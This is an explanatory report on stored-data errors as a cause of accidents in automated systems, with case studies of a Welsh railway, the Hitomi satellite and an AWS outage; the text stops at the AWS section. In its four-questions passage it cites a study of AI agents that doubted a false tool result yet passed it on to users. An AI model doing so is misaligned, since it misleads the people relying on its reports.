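# Corrupted configuration and reference data as a failure route for autonomous operational agents

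## How an agent can obey every rule and still cause harm

Automated systems act partly on their own measurements and partly on data that a person or another program stored earlier. A train's control system looks up the speed limit for the next stretch of line, a satellite's flight software relies on stored figures for its thrusters, and a robotaxi follows a map. If any of this data is wrong, the system can work exactly as its designers intended and still cause an accident. Bad stored data played a part in the loss of the Japanese satellite Hitomi in 2016, the disappearance of speed restrictions from a Welsh railway in 2017 and an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025.

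Such an accident can happen without any component failing. Thomas (2024), in an introduction to the hazard-analysis method STPA, describes a case in which the hardware and software both worked as designed and an unplanned interaction caused the trouble. In Thomas's general diagram of a control loop, a controller has a "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. It forms these beliefs from feedback and other information, and chooses actions based on them. Stored data is part of that other information, so if the data is false, even a faultless control algorithm will choose the wrong action.

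### Stored data, live readings and planted instructions

An operational agent is software that chooses and carries out actions in a running system with little or no human approval of each step. It may be fixed automation, such as a program that brakes a train when it exceeds a set speed, or an AI model that repairs servers. Fixed automation makes only the comparisons its programmers wrote into it, while an AI model may find a contradiction that nobody foresaw.

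Configuration data is the stored settings that determine how a system behaves, such as control parameters, limits and permissions. Reference data is stored facts about the world that a system looks up instead of observing, such as maps, schedules, lists and procedures. The two overlap. The glossary in *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network of safety engineers, gives the positions of airways and navigation aids as an example of configuration data, because they fit a general air traffic program to one particular airspace. Those positions are also facts about the world. For an AI model, a sentence in its instructions describing the network it is working on is also reference data.

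Unlike configuration and reference data, a live sensor reading measures the world at about the time of use. Sensors also fail, but a failing sensor often gives readings that jump, freeze or disagree with those of its neighbours. A wrong stored value stays the same every time software reads it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the risks from AI partly by who, if anyone, means harm. In misuse it is the user, and in misalignment the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Mistakes involve no adversary. The paper's example is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line and causes an outage because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Planted instructions are a separate problem, in which an attacker places text where an agent will read it so that the agent does something its operator never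 asked for.

An attacker could also alter a number in a table, and the agent would go wrong in the same way as it would after an accidental error. The defences differ, though, because access controls and digital signatures keep outsiders from changing a value but don't catch an honest employee's typing error.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper. They expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they think severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. By "severe" they mean harm to humanity as a whole, so their judgement is of little use for estimating how often agents will wreck a satellite or a bridge.

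### The rule and the record

In a hypothetical case, a 30-tonne autonomous truck comes to a bridge that can safely carry 18 tonnes. The truck may cross only if its mass is within the bridge's recorded limit, but the table in its computer wrongly lists that limit as 48 tonnes. The computer compares 30 with 48 and permits the crossing, so the truck drives onto the bridge and overloads it by 12 tonnes. The truck's log records that the safety check was passed.

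Some notation makes the fault easier to see. Let *a* stand for the action (driving 30 tonnes across), *w* for the actual state of the world and *d* for the recorded data. Let *g* be the rule, a test that comes out true when the action is permitted. The people who wrote the rule wanted this test:

g(a, w): 30 ≤ 18, which is false.

The truck has no access to *w*. It can only compute this one:

g(a, d): 30 ≤ 48, which is true.

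Passing the second test guarantees passing the first only where *d* matches *w* in the respects that *g* uses. If the table gave the wrong year of construction for the bridge, it would do no harm, because this rule doesn't use the year. Even an error in the limit matters only for vehicles above 18 tonnes and up to 48, where the two tests disagree. A 12-tonne van crosses safely, and the rule correctly stops a 50-tonne crane. Thousands of vans could cross without revealing the error, and their safe crossings would be no evidence of whether a 30-tonne truck could cross safely.

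The direction of the error also matters. If the table had listed 12 instead of 48, the truck would have made an unnecessary detour, but no vehicle that passed the test could have overloaded the bridge. For safety alone, the recorded limit only needs to be no higher than the true one.

The same dependence appears in more ambitious schemes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, in the strongest case a formal proof. The proof shows that the system meets a safety specification relative to a "world model", a description of how the system and its surroundings behave. The model need not be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting, and it should be conservative where feasible. This approach is sound, but if the world model contains the incorrect figure of 48, a valid proof will still certify the truck's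 crossing.

Adding rules does not help either. If an operator forbade any action that would damage a public structure, the truck would still check that rule against the same table. Testing the software more thoroughly has a similar limit, because testing *g* with good data provides no information about *d*. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), in the previous edition of its guidance, notes that hardware and software may change fairly rarely once engineers have assured them, but data changes much more often, and engineers cannot always revisit the safety argument each time the data changes.

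### Four ways to get 48

The truck could have ended up with the number 48 in any of four ways.

A configuration or reference value may be wrong from the start, for example because a clerk misread a handwritten 1 as a 4 or mistook one column for the next. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's glossary defines a data error as a discrepancy between a value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one, but the true and specified values can differ. If the engineer's form already had the wrong number on it, the clerk's entry matches the specified value but is still false, and proofreading it against the form would not reveal the error.

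The data may be stale, meaning that it was once right but no longer matches the world. Suppose the bridge could carry 48 tonnes when it opened, inspectors later found corrosion and cut the limit to 18, and the truck has not yet received the new figure. One of the glossary's definitions of timeliness is the delay between a change in the real world and when the matching database update becomes available to the user. During that delay, the table still lists the 48-tonne limit. Staleness is hard to find by inspecting the data because nobody has altered it, so a log of edits would contain nothing suspicious.

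The bridge's own limit may be missing from the table. If the designers had the software treat a gap as "do not cross", the truck stops. But the software may instead use a default, and 48 tonnes might be the general limit for the road network, applied wherever the table has no entry. Worse, if the table lists only bridges with special restrictions, the software can't distinguish a bridge whose row was lost from an unrestricted one. The guidance calls missing data "dark data" and requires an assessment of its effects.

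Finally, 48 may be right but applied to the wrong bridge. Every entry in the table is correct, but two bridges on the same road have similar names, and the software looks up the newer one instead of the older one. The Safety-Critical Systems Club describes a similar problem, called aliasing, in which different records become indistinguishable. In its example, two patients with similar names end up sharing one set of medical records.

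The truck makes the same comparison each time, but the errors need different remedies. An expiry date on each entry would expose the stale limit but not the clerk's slip. Unique bridge numbers would prevent the mix-up of names, but corrosion could still make a listed limit out of date.

### Why a second reader of the same table adds no protection

Requiring a second agent or a person in a control room to approve the crossing beforehand would not catch the error if they check the same table. They would also compare 30 with 48 and approve the crossing.

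Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines it for nuclear plants as the concurrent failure of two or more structures, systems or components when a single event triggers one systematic fault or several causally related ones. After reviewing such events at reactors between 1980 and 1995, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that they can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems. Redundancy protects against independent faults, so the failures that remain come from shared ones.

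An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the benefit of adding agents runs out. Suppose that, among crossings the truck should refuse, the table wrongly permits 1 in 1,000. When the table is right, each agent still mistakenly approves 1 in 100, independently of the others. One agent alone then approves about 1.1% of these dangerous crossings. Two agents who must both agree approve about 0.11%, a tenfold improvement that comes entirely from catching each other's slips. Requiring a third to agree lowers the figure to about 0.10%, and adding more agents cannot bring it below the table's own error rate of 0.1%.

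This problem affects two of the remedies that Shah and colleagues suggest for AI mistakes. One is a "shield" that verifies that an action is safe before the agent carries it out. A shield that reads the agent's own table works like the supervisor just described. The other remedy is to make the AI system more capable. Greater capability doesn't improve a comparison as simple as 30 with 48, so it helps only if the model uses it to look for evidence outside the table.

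Another common safeguard is a plausibility check, which tests whether a value is of a permitted type and within a permitted range. It would catch a limit of 480 tonnes, a negative limit, or a word where a number should be. It passes 48 because many bridges can carry 48 tonnes, and it doesn't test whether this one can. A range narrow enough to exclude 48 would also reject the correct limits of many sound bridges.

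A cross-check compares a value with a second source that does not derive from the first. A map from another company does not count as a second source if both companies bought their limits from the same register, because both maps would then show the same 48. The table below shows how some common checks would fare if the limit had been wrong from the start.

| Check | What it compares 48 with | Outcome |
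|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | The range for all bridges, say 3 to 60 tonnes | Passes |
| Checksum or digital signature | The value as someone first saved it | Passes |
| Backup copy of the table | Another 48 | Passes |
| Comparison with the previous version | The earlier entry, also 48 | Passes |
| Bridge inspector's own report | 18 | Fails |
| Weight limit sign at the bridge | 18 | Fails |

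The Safety-Critical Systems Club makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of techniques. It lists a "ground-truth check", which inspects data against physical measurements, as protecting fidelity, its term for how well data maps to the real thing. It does not list range checks as protecting fidelity, and it says keeping the same dataset in several places helps with access and record-keeping, not correctness.

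A cross-check can show that two sources disagree, but not which one is right. The sign at the bridge could be the one that is out of date. This hardly matters for the truck, which loses only a few minutes by stopping, but an aircraft or a power grid may have no such easy fallback.

A second source is also useless if nobody acts on it. Truckers News' *Historic ND bridge collapses; bad GPS directions faulted* reports that a truck weighing more than 42 tons collapsed a North Dakota bridge with a posted limit of 14 tons. The truck's owner said the driver had followed directions from Google Maps. The driver was human, but the route was what this report calls a suspect input, one that the agent has some available reason to doubt. Here the reason was the bridge's posted limit.

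### Four questions for every case

Accidents of this kind happen in similar ways, but what could have stopped them varies a good deal. The same four questions apply to each.

1. What was wrong in the data? For the truck, a limit 30 tonnes too high. How it came to be wrong decides which remedy would have worked.
2. What contrary evidence existed? There was a sign and an inspector's report. In some cases there may be nothing, and then only better data would have helped.
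3. Who or what could have seen it? A report in an engineer's filing cabinet is no use to a truck. The sign is of use only if the truck has a camera and some software that compares the sign with the table.
4. What happened when someone or something did see it? An agent that registers the sign and drives on no longer fits comfortably under "mistakes" as Shah and colleagues define them, since their definition requires that the system did not know harm would follow. The possibility is a real one: Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, found AI agents that questioned a false search result or calculation in their reasoning and then passed it on to the user anyway.

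## Speed restrictions that vanished: the Cambrian Coast railway, 2017

On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Cambrian Coast line in Wales without receiving any of the temporary speed restrictions in force there. The fourth approached a level crossing at about 80 km/h, where the limit was 30 km/h. Nobody was hurt. The final report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), concludes that a piece of software had stopped running, probably because of a corrupted database. The control centre's screen still showed every restriction as active.

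### How a restriction reaches a train

The line has no signals beside the track. Since 2011 it has used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System. A control centre at Machynlleth sends each train a "movement authority" by radio, which permits the train to travel along a specified part of the railway and includes the maximum speed. The driver sees that speed on a display in the cab, and equipment on the train supervises it automatically.

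A computer called the radio block centre issues the movement authorities. It kept the track layout, gradients and normal speed limits in permanent memory, but temporary speed restrictions in volatile memory, which a restart wipes.

Signallers enter temporary restrictions through a separate system called GEST, which consists of a terminal and a server. The server saves each restriction in its own database and sends it to the block centre. The block centre sends back the version it holds, and the server compares this with what the signaller entered. The terminal then shows flags at the two ends of the restriction, green if the two versions match and red if they don't.

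Seven speed restrictions were in force that October, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. On a conventional line, trackside signs would also have marked them, but lines with in-cab signalling don't have these signs.

### The restart

The GEST database holds each restriction in two forms, one for signallers that gives its location in kilometres along the line, and one for trains that gives its distance from a transponder between the rails. A shared identity, such as "TSR01", links the two. Logs show that the data was still correct on 27 September. In RAIB's reconstruction, one of these identities became corrupted some time after that.

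The corruption had no effect until the main GEST server reset and its standby took over. The standby read the database and tried to match the two forms of each restriction. When it failed to find a matching pair, the Operation thread stopped. This thread is the part of the program that carries data between the signallers' terminal and the block centre. Trains still received the right limits because the block centre already had them in memory.

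Just after 23:00 on 19 October, equipment on a train at Machynlleth station requested a stretch of line that it had already released and that now belonged to another train. The block centre's software responds to such conflicts by restarting, which at that time happened 10 to 12 times a year. The restart wiped the temporary speed restrictions. The GEST server should then have resent them, but the thread that did this was no longer running.

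The signallers followed their procedure, which was to compare the restrictions on the GEST terminal with a printed list kept beside it and, if the two matched, click a button to let trains move again. The software should have kept that button inactive unless the block centre held the right data, but it activated it anyway. Trains were running again by about 23:19.

The flags on the terminal were left over from before the restart. The Operation thread sent the terminal only changes, so when the thread stopped, the terminal kept displaying the last data it had received. The printed list was a second source, and comparing it with the block centre's memory would have exposed the fault at once, but the signallers were comparing it with an old copy of the same list on the terminal.

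No alarm sounded because nothing monitored the thread inside the server that connected its links to the terminal and the block centre. The server exchanged messages with each of them every half second, and a break in either link would have raised an alarm, but both links were working.

The signs of the failure were easy to miss. When the thread stopped, an "unknown exception" message would have appeared briefly on a screen in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and RAIB doubts that staff would have understood it. After the restart, the flags would have come back all at once instead of one by one, but the signallers' procedure did not require them to watch for this.

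The corrupted database is only a probable cause, because staff deleted the database and overwrote event logs while trying to restore the service. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi STS), built a replica of the system in France. Stopping the Operation thread on the replica reproduced the failure, and no other fault the engineers tried matched it. They also showed that a corrupted identity could stop the thread. On the day of the failure, the affected server restarted properly after staff cleared its database. This is strong evidence, but RAIB could not establish what had corrupted the data.

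### Why missing data looked like permission

After the restart, the block centre had no temporary speed restrictions in its memory, and its software interpreted this as none being in force. An empty list looks the same whether Network Rail, which owns the line, has lifted every restriction or a server has failed to deliver seven of them. The block centre therefore sent out valid movement authorities with the normal speed limits. The equipment on the trains could not detect the omission because nothing in the messages was wrong in itself.

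A train without a movement authority has no permission to proceed. Network Rail told RAIB that most of the block centre's failures involved missing authorities, and these delayed trains without endangering anyone. A temporary speed restriction, however, limits what a train is permitted to do, so losing it allows the train to go faster than it should.

The terminal's software similarly treated the lack of new messages as a sign that nothing had changed. If the flags had disappeared when updates stopped, the signallers would have known something was wrong before they let the trains go.

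HS1, the high-speed line from London St Pancras, has a safer arrangement. It keeps speed restrictions in the interlocking, the trackside equipment that prevents conflicting routes. After a restart, the control system reads the state of the line from the interlocking, so the screen shows what the equipment actually holds. HS1's operator described this arrangement in a reply that Stewart (2020), writing for the rail regulator, passed on to RAIB.

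### What 80 km/h did to the warning time

RAIB's report doesn't give the distance from which people at the crossing could see a train, so this calculation uses figures from another crossing. RAIB's *Pedestrian struck by a train at Bourneview footpath crossing* (2025) covers a crossing in south London where pedestrians have to walk 9 metres to get clear. Network Rail assumes a walking speed of 1.189 metres per second, which gives a crossing time of 7.6 seconds, and rounds this up to 8.

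Suppose that people at the Welsh crossing also needed 8 seconds, and that the 30 km/h limit gave them exactly that:

- At 30 km/h a train covers 8.3 metres per second, so people must be able to see it from about 67 metres away.
- At 80 km/h it covers 22.2 metres per second, so it travels those 67 metres in 3 seconds.

In 3 seconds, a pedestrian who stepped out just before the train came into view would have covered about 3.6 of the 9 metres.

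The true sighting distance may have been longer, but it was probably below 178 metres. At that distance, even a train at 80 km/h takes 8 seconds to arrive, so a limit of 30 km/h would have been unnecessary. Whatever the distance, the higher speed left people with three eighths of the warning time the restriction was meant to give them.

The loss mattered less elsewhere. RAIB's interim report *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) notes that many of the missing restrictions covered places where trains already ran slowly because of a nearby station or a permanent limit.

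### The driver who noticed

The fourth train, the 08:52 from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, passed through the 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02. The driver then told the signaller that the display was not taking account of temporary restrictions. RAIB doesn't record how the driver knew. The restriction had been there since 2014, so the driver may have remembered it from earlier trips, and the railway's Rule Book requires drivers to read weekly notices that list restrictions. Neither the driver's memory nor the notices depended on the GEST server, so either could reveal its error.

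A technician then found that no trains were receiving the restrictions. Several resets failed to bring them back. Staff eventually cleared the database, typed the restrictions in again and sent out a test train at reduced speed to confirm that they appeared in the cab. Normal service resumed at 15:50.

Three drivers had already travelled the line that morning and reported nothing, although they too should have read the notices and reported any missing restriction. RAIB calls this undesirable but makes no recommendation about it. It reasons that the signalling system is supposed to manage temporary restrictions to safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. If the system does that, safety should not depend on drivers remembering the restrictions. RAIB adds that staff rely heavily on the displayed speed, which may override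 what they recall from the notices.

This is a good argument against designing a railway that relies on drivers' memories. Nobody's memory is so reliable that it fails only once in a billion hours. On conventional lines, drivers also have signs and an audible warning in the cab to remind them. Even the driver who noticed the fault did so only after passing through the restriction at 80 km/h.

The argument is weaker as a reason to disregard what drivers know, because it assumes that the system meets its target, and on 20 October it did not. One driver who notices and reports a fault is enough to reveal it, whereas preventing speeding would require every driver to remember every restriction. If, for illustration, each driver independently had a one in four chance of noticing and reporting the fault, the chance of at least one report from the first four drivers would be 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%,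 and from the first ten about 94%. The real rate is unknown, and some of the three earlier drivers may have slowed from memory without reporting anything.

RAIB lists prompt reporting by drivers among its "learning points", which carry less weight than recommendations. Since the incident, maintenance staff have checked daily that trains are receiving the restrictions. This check is more dependable than memory, but it could take up to a day to reveal a fault, whereas this driver reported the fault less than three hours after the first train of the morning.

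### How the design passed its reviews

Ansaldo STS had built GEST only to safety integrity level 2. Its designers intended the signallers' check of the screen to compensate for this. The check could work only if the data on the screen came back from the block centre by a different route from the one that carried restrictions there. None of the requirements documents included this condition. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain developed the software. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably didn't know that separate routes were needed.

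One of the original system requirements might have helped. It required the block centre to send all its restrictions repeatedly and the display to be updated permanently from them, but the software requirements had no matching item. The hazard analysis covered the danger of an incorrect display, but not the fact that one thread served both the upload and the screen. The test meant to confirm that the display was right didn't check what would happen if the software failed.

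The safety case relied on work for a French high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg, whose design was unfinished. The French project later moved its temporary restrictions into permanent memory because track maintenance staff, not signallers, had the GEST terminals there and would have had to check the restrictions after every restart. The change also happened to remove the weakness that later caused the Cambrian failure. Ansaldo STS could have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

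Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, came close to finding the problem. It asked for proof that someone had fully assessed the French version of GEST, and gave this query its most serious rating. Ansaldo STS sent a review by the French state railway, SNCF, and the assessor closed the query before the French design was final. RAIB says leaving the query open might have led Network Rail's review panel to ask for more evidence.

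European standards gave Network Rail, the client, a significant part in setting the requirements. It reviewed the documents but missed the same gaps. RAIB concludes that Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine them rigorously, because this was an early use of the technology in Britain.

### The five recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations, and the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, had closed all of them by March 2024.

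1. Network Rail should create a mandatory safety procedure for its role as a client buying safety-critical software. Stewart (2023) reported this closed after the industry body RSSB issued a standard covering the whole sector.
2. Hitachi STS should review how it designs and checks such software, including whether it looks for missing separate data paths. Stewart listed this as implemented in December 2020.
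3. Network Rail should improve how the industry collects and shares lessons from software failures. Stewart (2024) reported this closed, following the publication of a library of case studies, mainly from outside rail.
4. Network Rail and Hitachi STS should make sure that staff save the data needed for an investigation. According to Stewart (2021), a new maintenance instruction explains how to extract it before restarting the systems.
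5. Hitachi STS should provide a technical fix so that the block centre has the correct restrictions after a restart. It now keeps them in permanent memory, and Stewart reports that Network Rail has used the new system since May 2022.

With the new memory, the block centre no longer needs GEST to resend the restrictions after a restart, which was the step at which the data was lost. Network Rail tested the new system, but Stewart notes that testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave. The safety claim rests mainly on compliance with European development standards, and earlier versions of those standards already applied to the original Cambrian project.

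## Wrong thruster parameters: the loss of the Hitomi satellite, 2016

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray observatory, broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) had spent ¥31 billion (US$286 million) on it, according to Scientific American's *Software Error Doomed Japanese Hitomi Spacecraft*, and astronomers got three days of observations.

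JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) traces the loss to two separate faults. A false estimate of the satellite's rotation made it turn slowly away from the Sun, which it could have survived. It then entered a safe mode that fired its thrusters, but the software controlling them used a table in which six numbers had the wrong sign. Ground staff had uploaded the table a month earlier.

### How Hitomi measured and changed its orientation

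Gyroscopes measured how fast the satellite was turning 32 times a second. The software added up these readings to work out which way the satellite pointed, which meant that small errors also accumulated. In JAXA's example, an error of 0.01 degrees per second puts the result out by 0.1 degrees after 10 seconds. A star tracker, which works out orientation from the positions of stars, doesn't accumulate errors this way, but it gives fewer readings, and none while the Earth blocks its view.

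A program called a Kalman filter compared the gyroscopes' result with the orientation measured from the stars and estimated how far off the gyroscopes were, which is called their bias. The software subtracted the bias from later gyroscope readings, which kept the calculated orientation accurate even when no stars were in view.

Hitomi turned using reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The wheels gradually stored momentum, so electromagnets called magnetic torquers pushed against the Earth's magnetic field to slow them. If the wheels reached their limit, the thrusters, which are small rocket engines, took over.

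### The false rotation

At 03:01 Japan time, Hitomi began a planned turn from the Crab Nebula towards a distant galaxy. Contact with the control station in Japan ended at 03:13, before the turn was complete. The Earth then blocked the star tracker's view until about 04:00. At about 04:10 the tracker locked onto stars again and the Kalman filter reset.

The designers had tuned the filter to react strongly after a reset so that observations could start sooner. The estimated bias therefore jumped after each reset, and the next few star readings brought it back down. This time the tracker lost its lock before the estimate came down, probably because too few bright stars were in view for its default settings. The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true bias was about 0.3.

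The gyroscopes correctly reported almost no rotation. The software subtracted 21.7 degrees per hour from this reading and calculated that the satellite was turning backwards at that rate, so the wheels turned it forwards to compensate. This made the satellite rotate at about 22 degrees per hour. The gyroscopes measured the rotation, but the software subtracted nearly all of it as bias and calculated that the satellite was still.

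The star tracker recovered at about 04:14 and gave correct readings. The software was set to ignore any star reading more than 1 degree away from its own estimate, because the tracker sometimes produced noisy readings and the gyroscopes were normally reliable. At 21.7 degrees per hour, the error in that estimate would pass 1 degree in less than three minutes and reach about 1.4 degrees after four. The software therefore rejected the correct readings, and the gap kept growing. A Moon lander rejected a correct altitude reading for a similar reason in 2023.

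### Six hours of contrary evidence

Hitomi also carried a sun sensor, which did not depend on the gyroscopes or the star tracker, but the software did not use it to decide when to enter safe mode. The sensor measured the Sun's direction reliably only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off, so the project team feared that using it would interrupt observations needlessly. The software instead calculated the Sun's direction from its own estimate of the satellite's orientation, which was wrong.

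The project had also considered an automatic response to a long run of missing star tracker updates, but left the response to ground staff. They could see a count of missed updates in the satellite's data but received too little instruction on what to do about it.

Stations in Spain and Australia received data from Hitomi at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. All three passes showed an abnormal orientation and odd temperatures, and two also showed low power. The first pass was more than four hours before the thrusters fired. Nobody was watching for these signs, because since 17 March JAXA had used overseas passes only to check the satellite's orbit. The latest step in its move towards routine operation was to start a turn at the end of the last Japanese pass and leave the satellite unmonitored for hours.

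The magnetic torquers can slow the wheels only if the software has the right orientation, so they also failed to do so. By the 09:52 pass, the wheels had stored 112 newton-metre-seconds of momentum, against a limit of 120, and the solar panels were pointing about 123 degrees away from the Sun. Hitomi probably passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10 and switched to its thruster safe mode. The momentum limit was the first automatic check to detect a problem, because the wheels' momentum was measured independently of the false estimate.

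### What the wrong signs did

In this safe mode, Hitomi switches to backup units, uses its thrusters to stop any fast rotation and looks for the Sun with its sun sensor. It then keeps its panels facing the Sun until the ground sends commands. With the right thruster parameters, the safe mode should have saved the satellite.

The software multiplies the turning force it needs by coefficients from the table to get a firing time for each of four thrusters. Firing all four for equal times has no turning effect, so the software saves fuel by subtracting the smallest of the four times from each. None of the coefficients should have been negative, but six of the 24 were.

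JAXA gives an example with simplified numbers, in which the satellite needs to turn in the negative direction around one axis:

| | Thruster 1 | Thruster 2 | Thruster 3 | Thruster 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing times from a correct table | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Firing times from the uploaded table | 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| After subtracting the smallest, −100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Thrusters 1 and 3 turn the satellite in the positive direction. The other two axes had the same fault, so an attempt to slow a positive rotation would speed it up. A thruster can't fire for a negative time, but the fuel-saving step turned the negative firing times into ordinary ones. A plausibility check that rejected negative coefficients would have caught all six errors.

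Hitomi had been turning at 0.006 degrees per second. JAXA calculated that the extended structure carrying some of its instruments would fail at about 90 degrees per second, and the solar panels at about 150. It estimated that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, half an hour after the switch to thrusters.

The satellite sent no data after 10:04, so this last stage is a reconstruction, but the evidence for it is good. When JAXA simulated the satellite with the parameters from the uploaded table, the spin rose until the panels would have broken off. Observations from the ground also roughly matched the calculated breaking speed.

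### How the table came to be wrong

After launch, Hitomi extended a long structure to hold some of its instruments at the right distance from its telescopes. This changed its mass distribution, so some control parameters had to change too. On 25 February, JAXA and the company supporting its operations also decided to adjust the thruster parameters to match the thrusters' actual performance in orbit. The plans written before launch did not include this adjustment, and the company and JAXA did not share the details of which parameters would change and how.

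An operator at the company used one program to calculate the coefficients and typed them into a second. Some coefficients were negative and had to be entered without their minus signs, but the operator left the signs in. The operator had used both programs before but had never done this task, and didn't know the signs had to be removed. The programs were development tools for experts, so there was no manual or training. Proofreading the entries against the first program's output would not have caught the error, because the two matched.

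The company should then have run the new parameters through a simulator. One employee asked another to do so, but only orally, and did not make clear that the thruster parameters had changed and needed checking. Nobody ran the simulation or asked for the result. JAXA did not make a final check, and neither organisation had a defined process for confirming the results before the next step. On 28 February an operator sent the parameters to the satellite on JAXA's instruction.

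### Separating the design choices from the data error

Each automatic step was correct given the information the software had:

| What the software did | What it had to go on | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the satellite with the wheels | A calculated rotation of 21.7 degrees per hour | The satellite was still |
| Rejected the star tracker's readings | A gap of more than 1 degree from its own estimate | The readings were right |
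| Stayed in normal operation | A calculated Sun direction within limits | The panels were turning away from the Sun |
| Switched to thrusters | Wheel momentum above the limit | The momentum was above the limit |
| Fired the thrusters to control the rotation | The uploaded table | The firing sped the rotation up |

The first three rows result from design choices, and the data error affects only the last. JAXA would probably have lost only some observing time if the same design had used correct thruster parameters. A better design would have saved Hitomi that day even with the wrong parameters, but they would still have been in place the next time it needed its thrusters.

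According to JAXA, a sun sensor with a wider view would have triggered a different safe mode, which uses the wheels and resets the estimated bias. The magnetic torquers would then have worked normally, and the satellite would not have needed its thrusters.

Most of the design choices served to increase observing time. JAXA found that the project's requirements for the control system covered observing conditions in detail but safety only briefly. The project manager was also responsible for the scientific results. Before launch, reviewers discussed the jump in the bias estimate and decided not to retune the filter, though not all of them agreed.

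These choices were less reckless than they look in hindsight, because the designers expected people on the ground to handle whatever the software missed. It was therefore a serious mistake to stop monitoring the overseas passes while the star tracker still had unexplained faults (JAXA lists 19 earlier ones).

### Why errors in a recovery mode are so dangerous

Hitomi used its gyroscopes, star tracker and wheels all the time, so a wrong setting for any of them had a good chance of showing up while staff were watching. The thruster table did no harm for 27 days because normal pointing didn't use it. Similarly, the corrupted database on the Cambrian line had no effect until a standby server had to read it.

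A safe mode also starts when other defences have failed, often while nobody is in contact. Hitomi switched to its thrusters within minutes of the end of the Australian pass, and its next contact with Japan was due at 16:40. Changing to backup hardware did not help, because the thruster parameters were wrong.

Testing a safe mode in orbit uses fuel and carries its own risks, so simulation is especially important. JAXA had rehearsed only launch day, the first day of critical operations and normal operations, so nobody had practised changing parameters.

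### What JAXA changed

Tsuneta (2016), in *X線天文衛星代替機の検討状況について*, a presentation on plans for a replacement satellite, sets out new rules that closely match the failures. Staff should normally upload only parameters that they verified before launch, and must simulate any others first. They may use only tools that they have shown to work in training. JAXA and its contractor must both double-check the results, and JAXA has final responsibility for every command. The project manager and the science lead must be different people.

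The simulation rule is the most relevant to what went wrong. But Hitomi's team already had a simulator, and someone had asked for a run, so the rule works only if people also follow the requirement to confirm the result.

Hitomi's replacement, XRISM, launched in September 2023. According to *「銀河を吹き渡る風をみる」X線天文衛星XRISM（くりずむ）* (Tashiro, 2024), an account of the project for physicists, XRISM's control system has three star trackers of a proven type, where Hitomi had two of a new design. Its sun sensor also has a wider view and helps to detect a wrong orientation.

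In 2019, partly on the advice of NASA engineers, the XRISM project added a final safeguard. If the gyroscopes register an impossibly fast rotation for a set time, the satellite shuts down its thrusters and everything else that controls its orientation. This would limit the damage from a wrong thruster table even if nobody had noticed the error. The shutdown creates a new risk, because the satellite's solar panels may then turn away from the Sun and its battery may drain. Ground stations therefore check XRISM at least once every three hours or so.

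Fujimoto and Watanabe (2026) write in *X線分光撮像衛星（XRISM）の運用状況について*, JAXA's latest status report, that XRISM had changed its orientation about 420 times by the end of July 2026. It has not entered safe mode or triggered its automatic fault response since observations began. This is good evidence that its normal control works, but it also means that no real emergency has tested the new recovery functions in that time. One option for freeing a stuck cover on its main instrument would require JAXA to disable the fault response while holding the satellite in an unusual orientation, which Fujimoto and Watanabe describe as a high-risk operation.

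## Automation applying an outdated plan: the Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

In the Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025, one program wrote correct data and another applied it too late, whereas Hitomi's thruster table was wrong from the moment an operator typed it. At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, lost every network address listed under its main name in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) puts the end of the disruption at 2:20 pm the next day, 14 hours and 32 minutes later. CRN's *Amazon’s Outage Root Cause, $581M Loss Potential And ‘Apology’* reports that the outage affected thousands of companies. The risk analysts CyberCube made a preliminary estimate of up to $581 million in insured losses.

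The programs involved were fixed automation, not AI models, unlike the tool in a 2026 incident at Amazon's retail business.

### Why a database keeps changing its addresses

Computers connect to each other using numerical addresses, but people and programs refer to services by name. The domain name system, or DNS, translates these names into addresses. A program sends the name to a nearby server called a resolver, which saves answers for a limited time. If the resolver has no saved answer, it gets one from the server that holds the official records.

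DynamoDB's domain name in a region points to hundreds of load balancers, which distribute requests among the computers behind them. Each load balancer has a weight that determines how often DNS gives out its address. AWS has to change the DNS records whenever it adds capacity, hardware fails or traffic shifts. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, far too many to update by hand.

A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers and weights for each of DynamoDB's names. Three identical workers, which AWS calls Enactors, apply the plans by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Each worker runs in a separate group of data centres, so the others can continue if one fails.

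Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk that December, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that each name has its own lock. One worker holds the lock while it changes the records for that name, and the others wait and try again.

### The race between two workers

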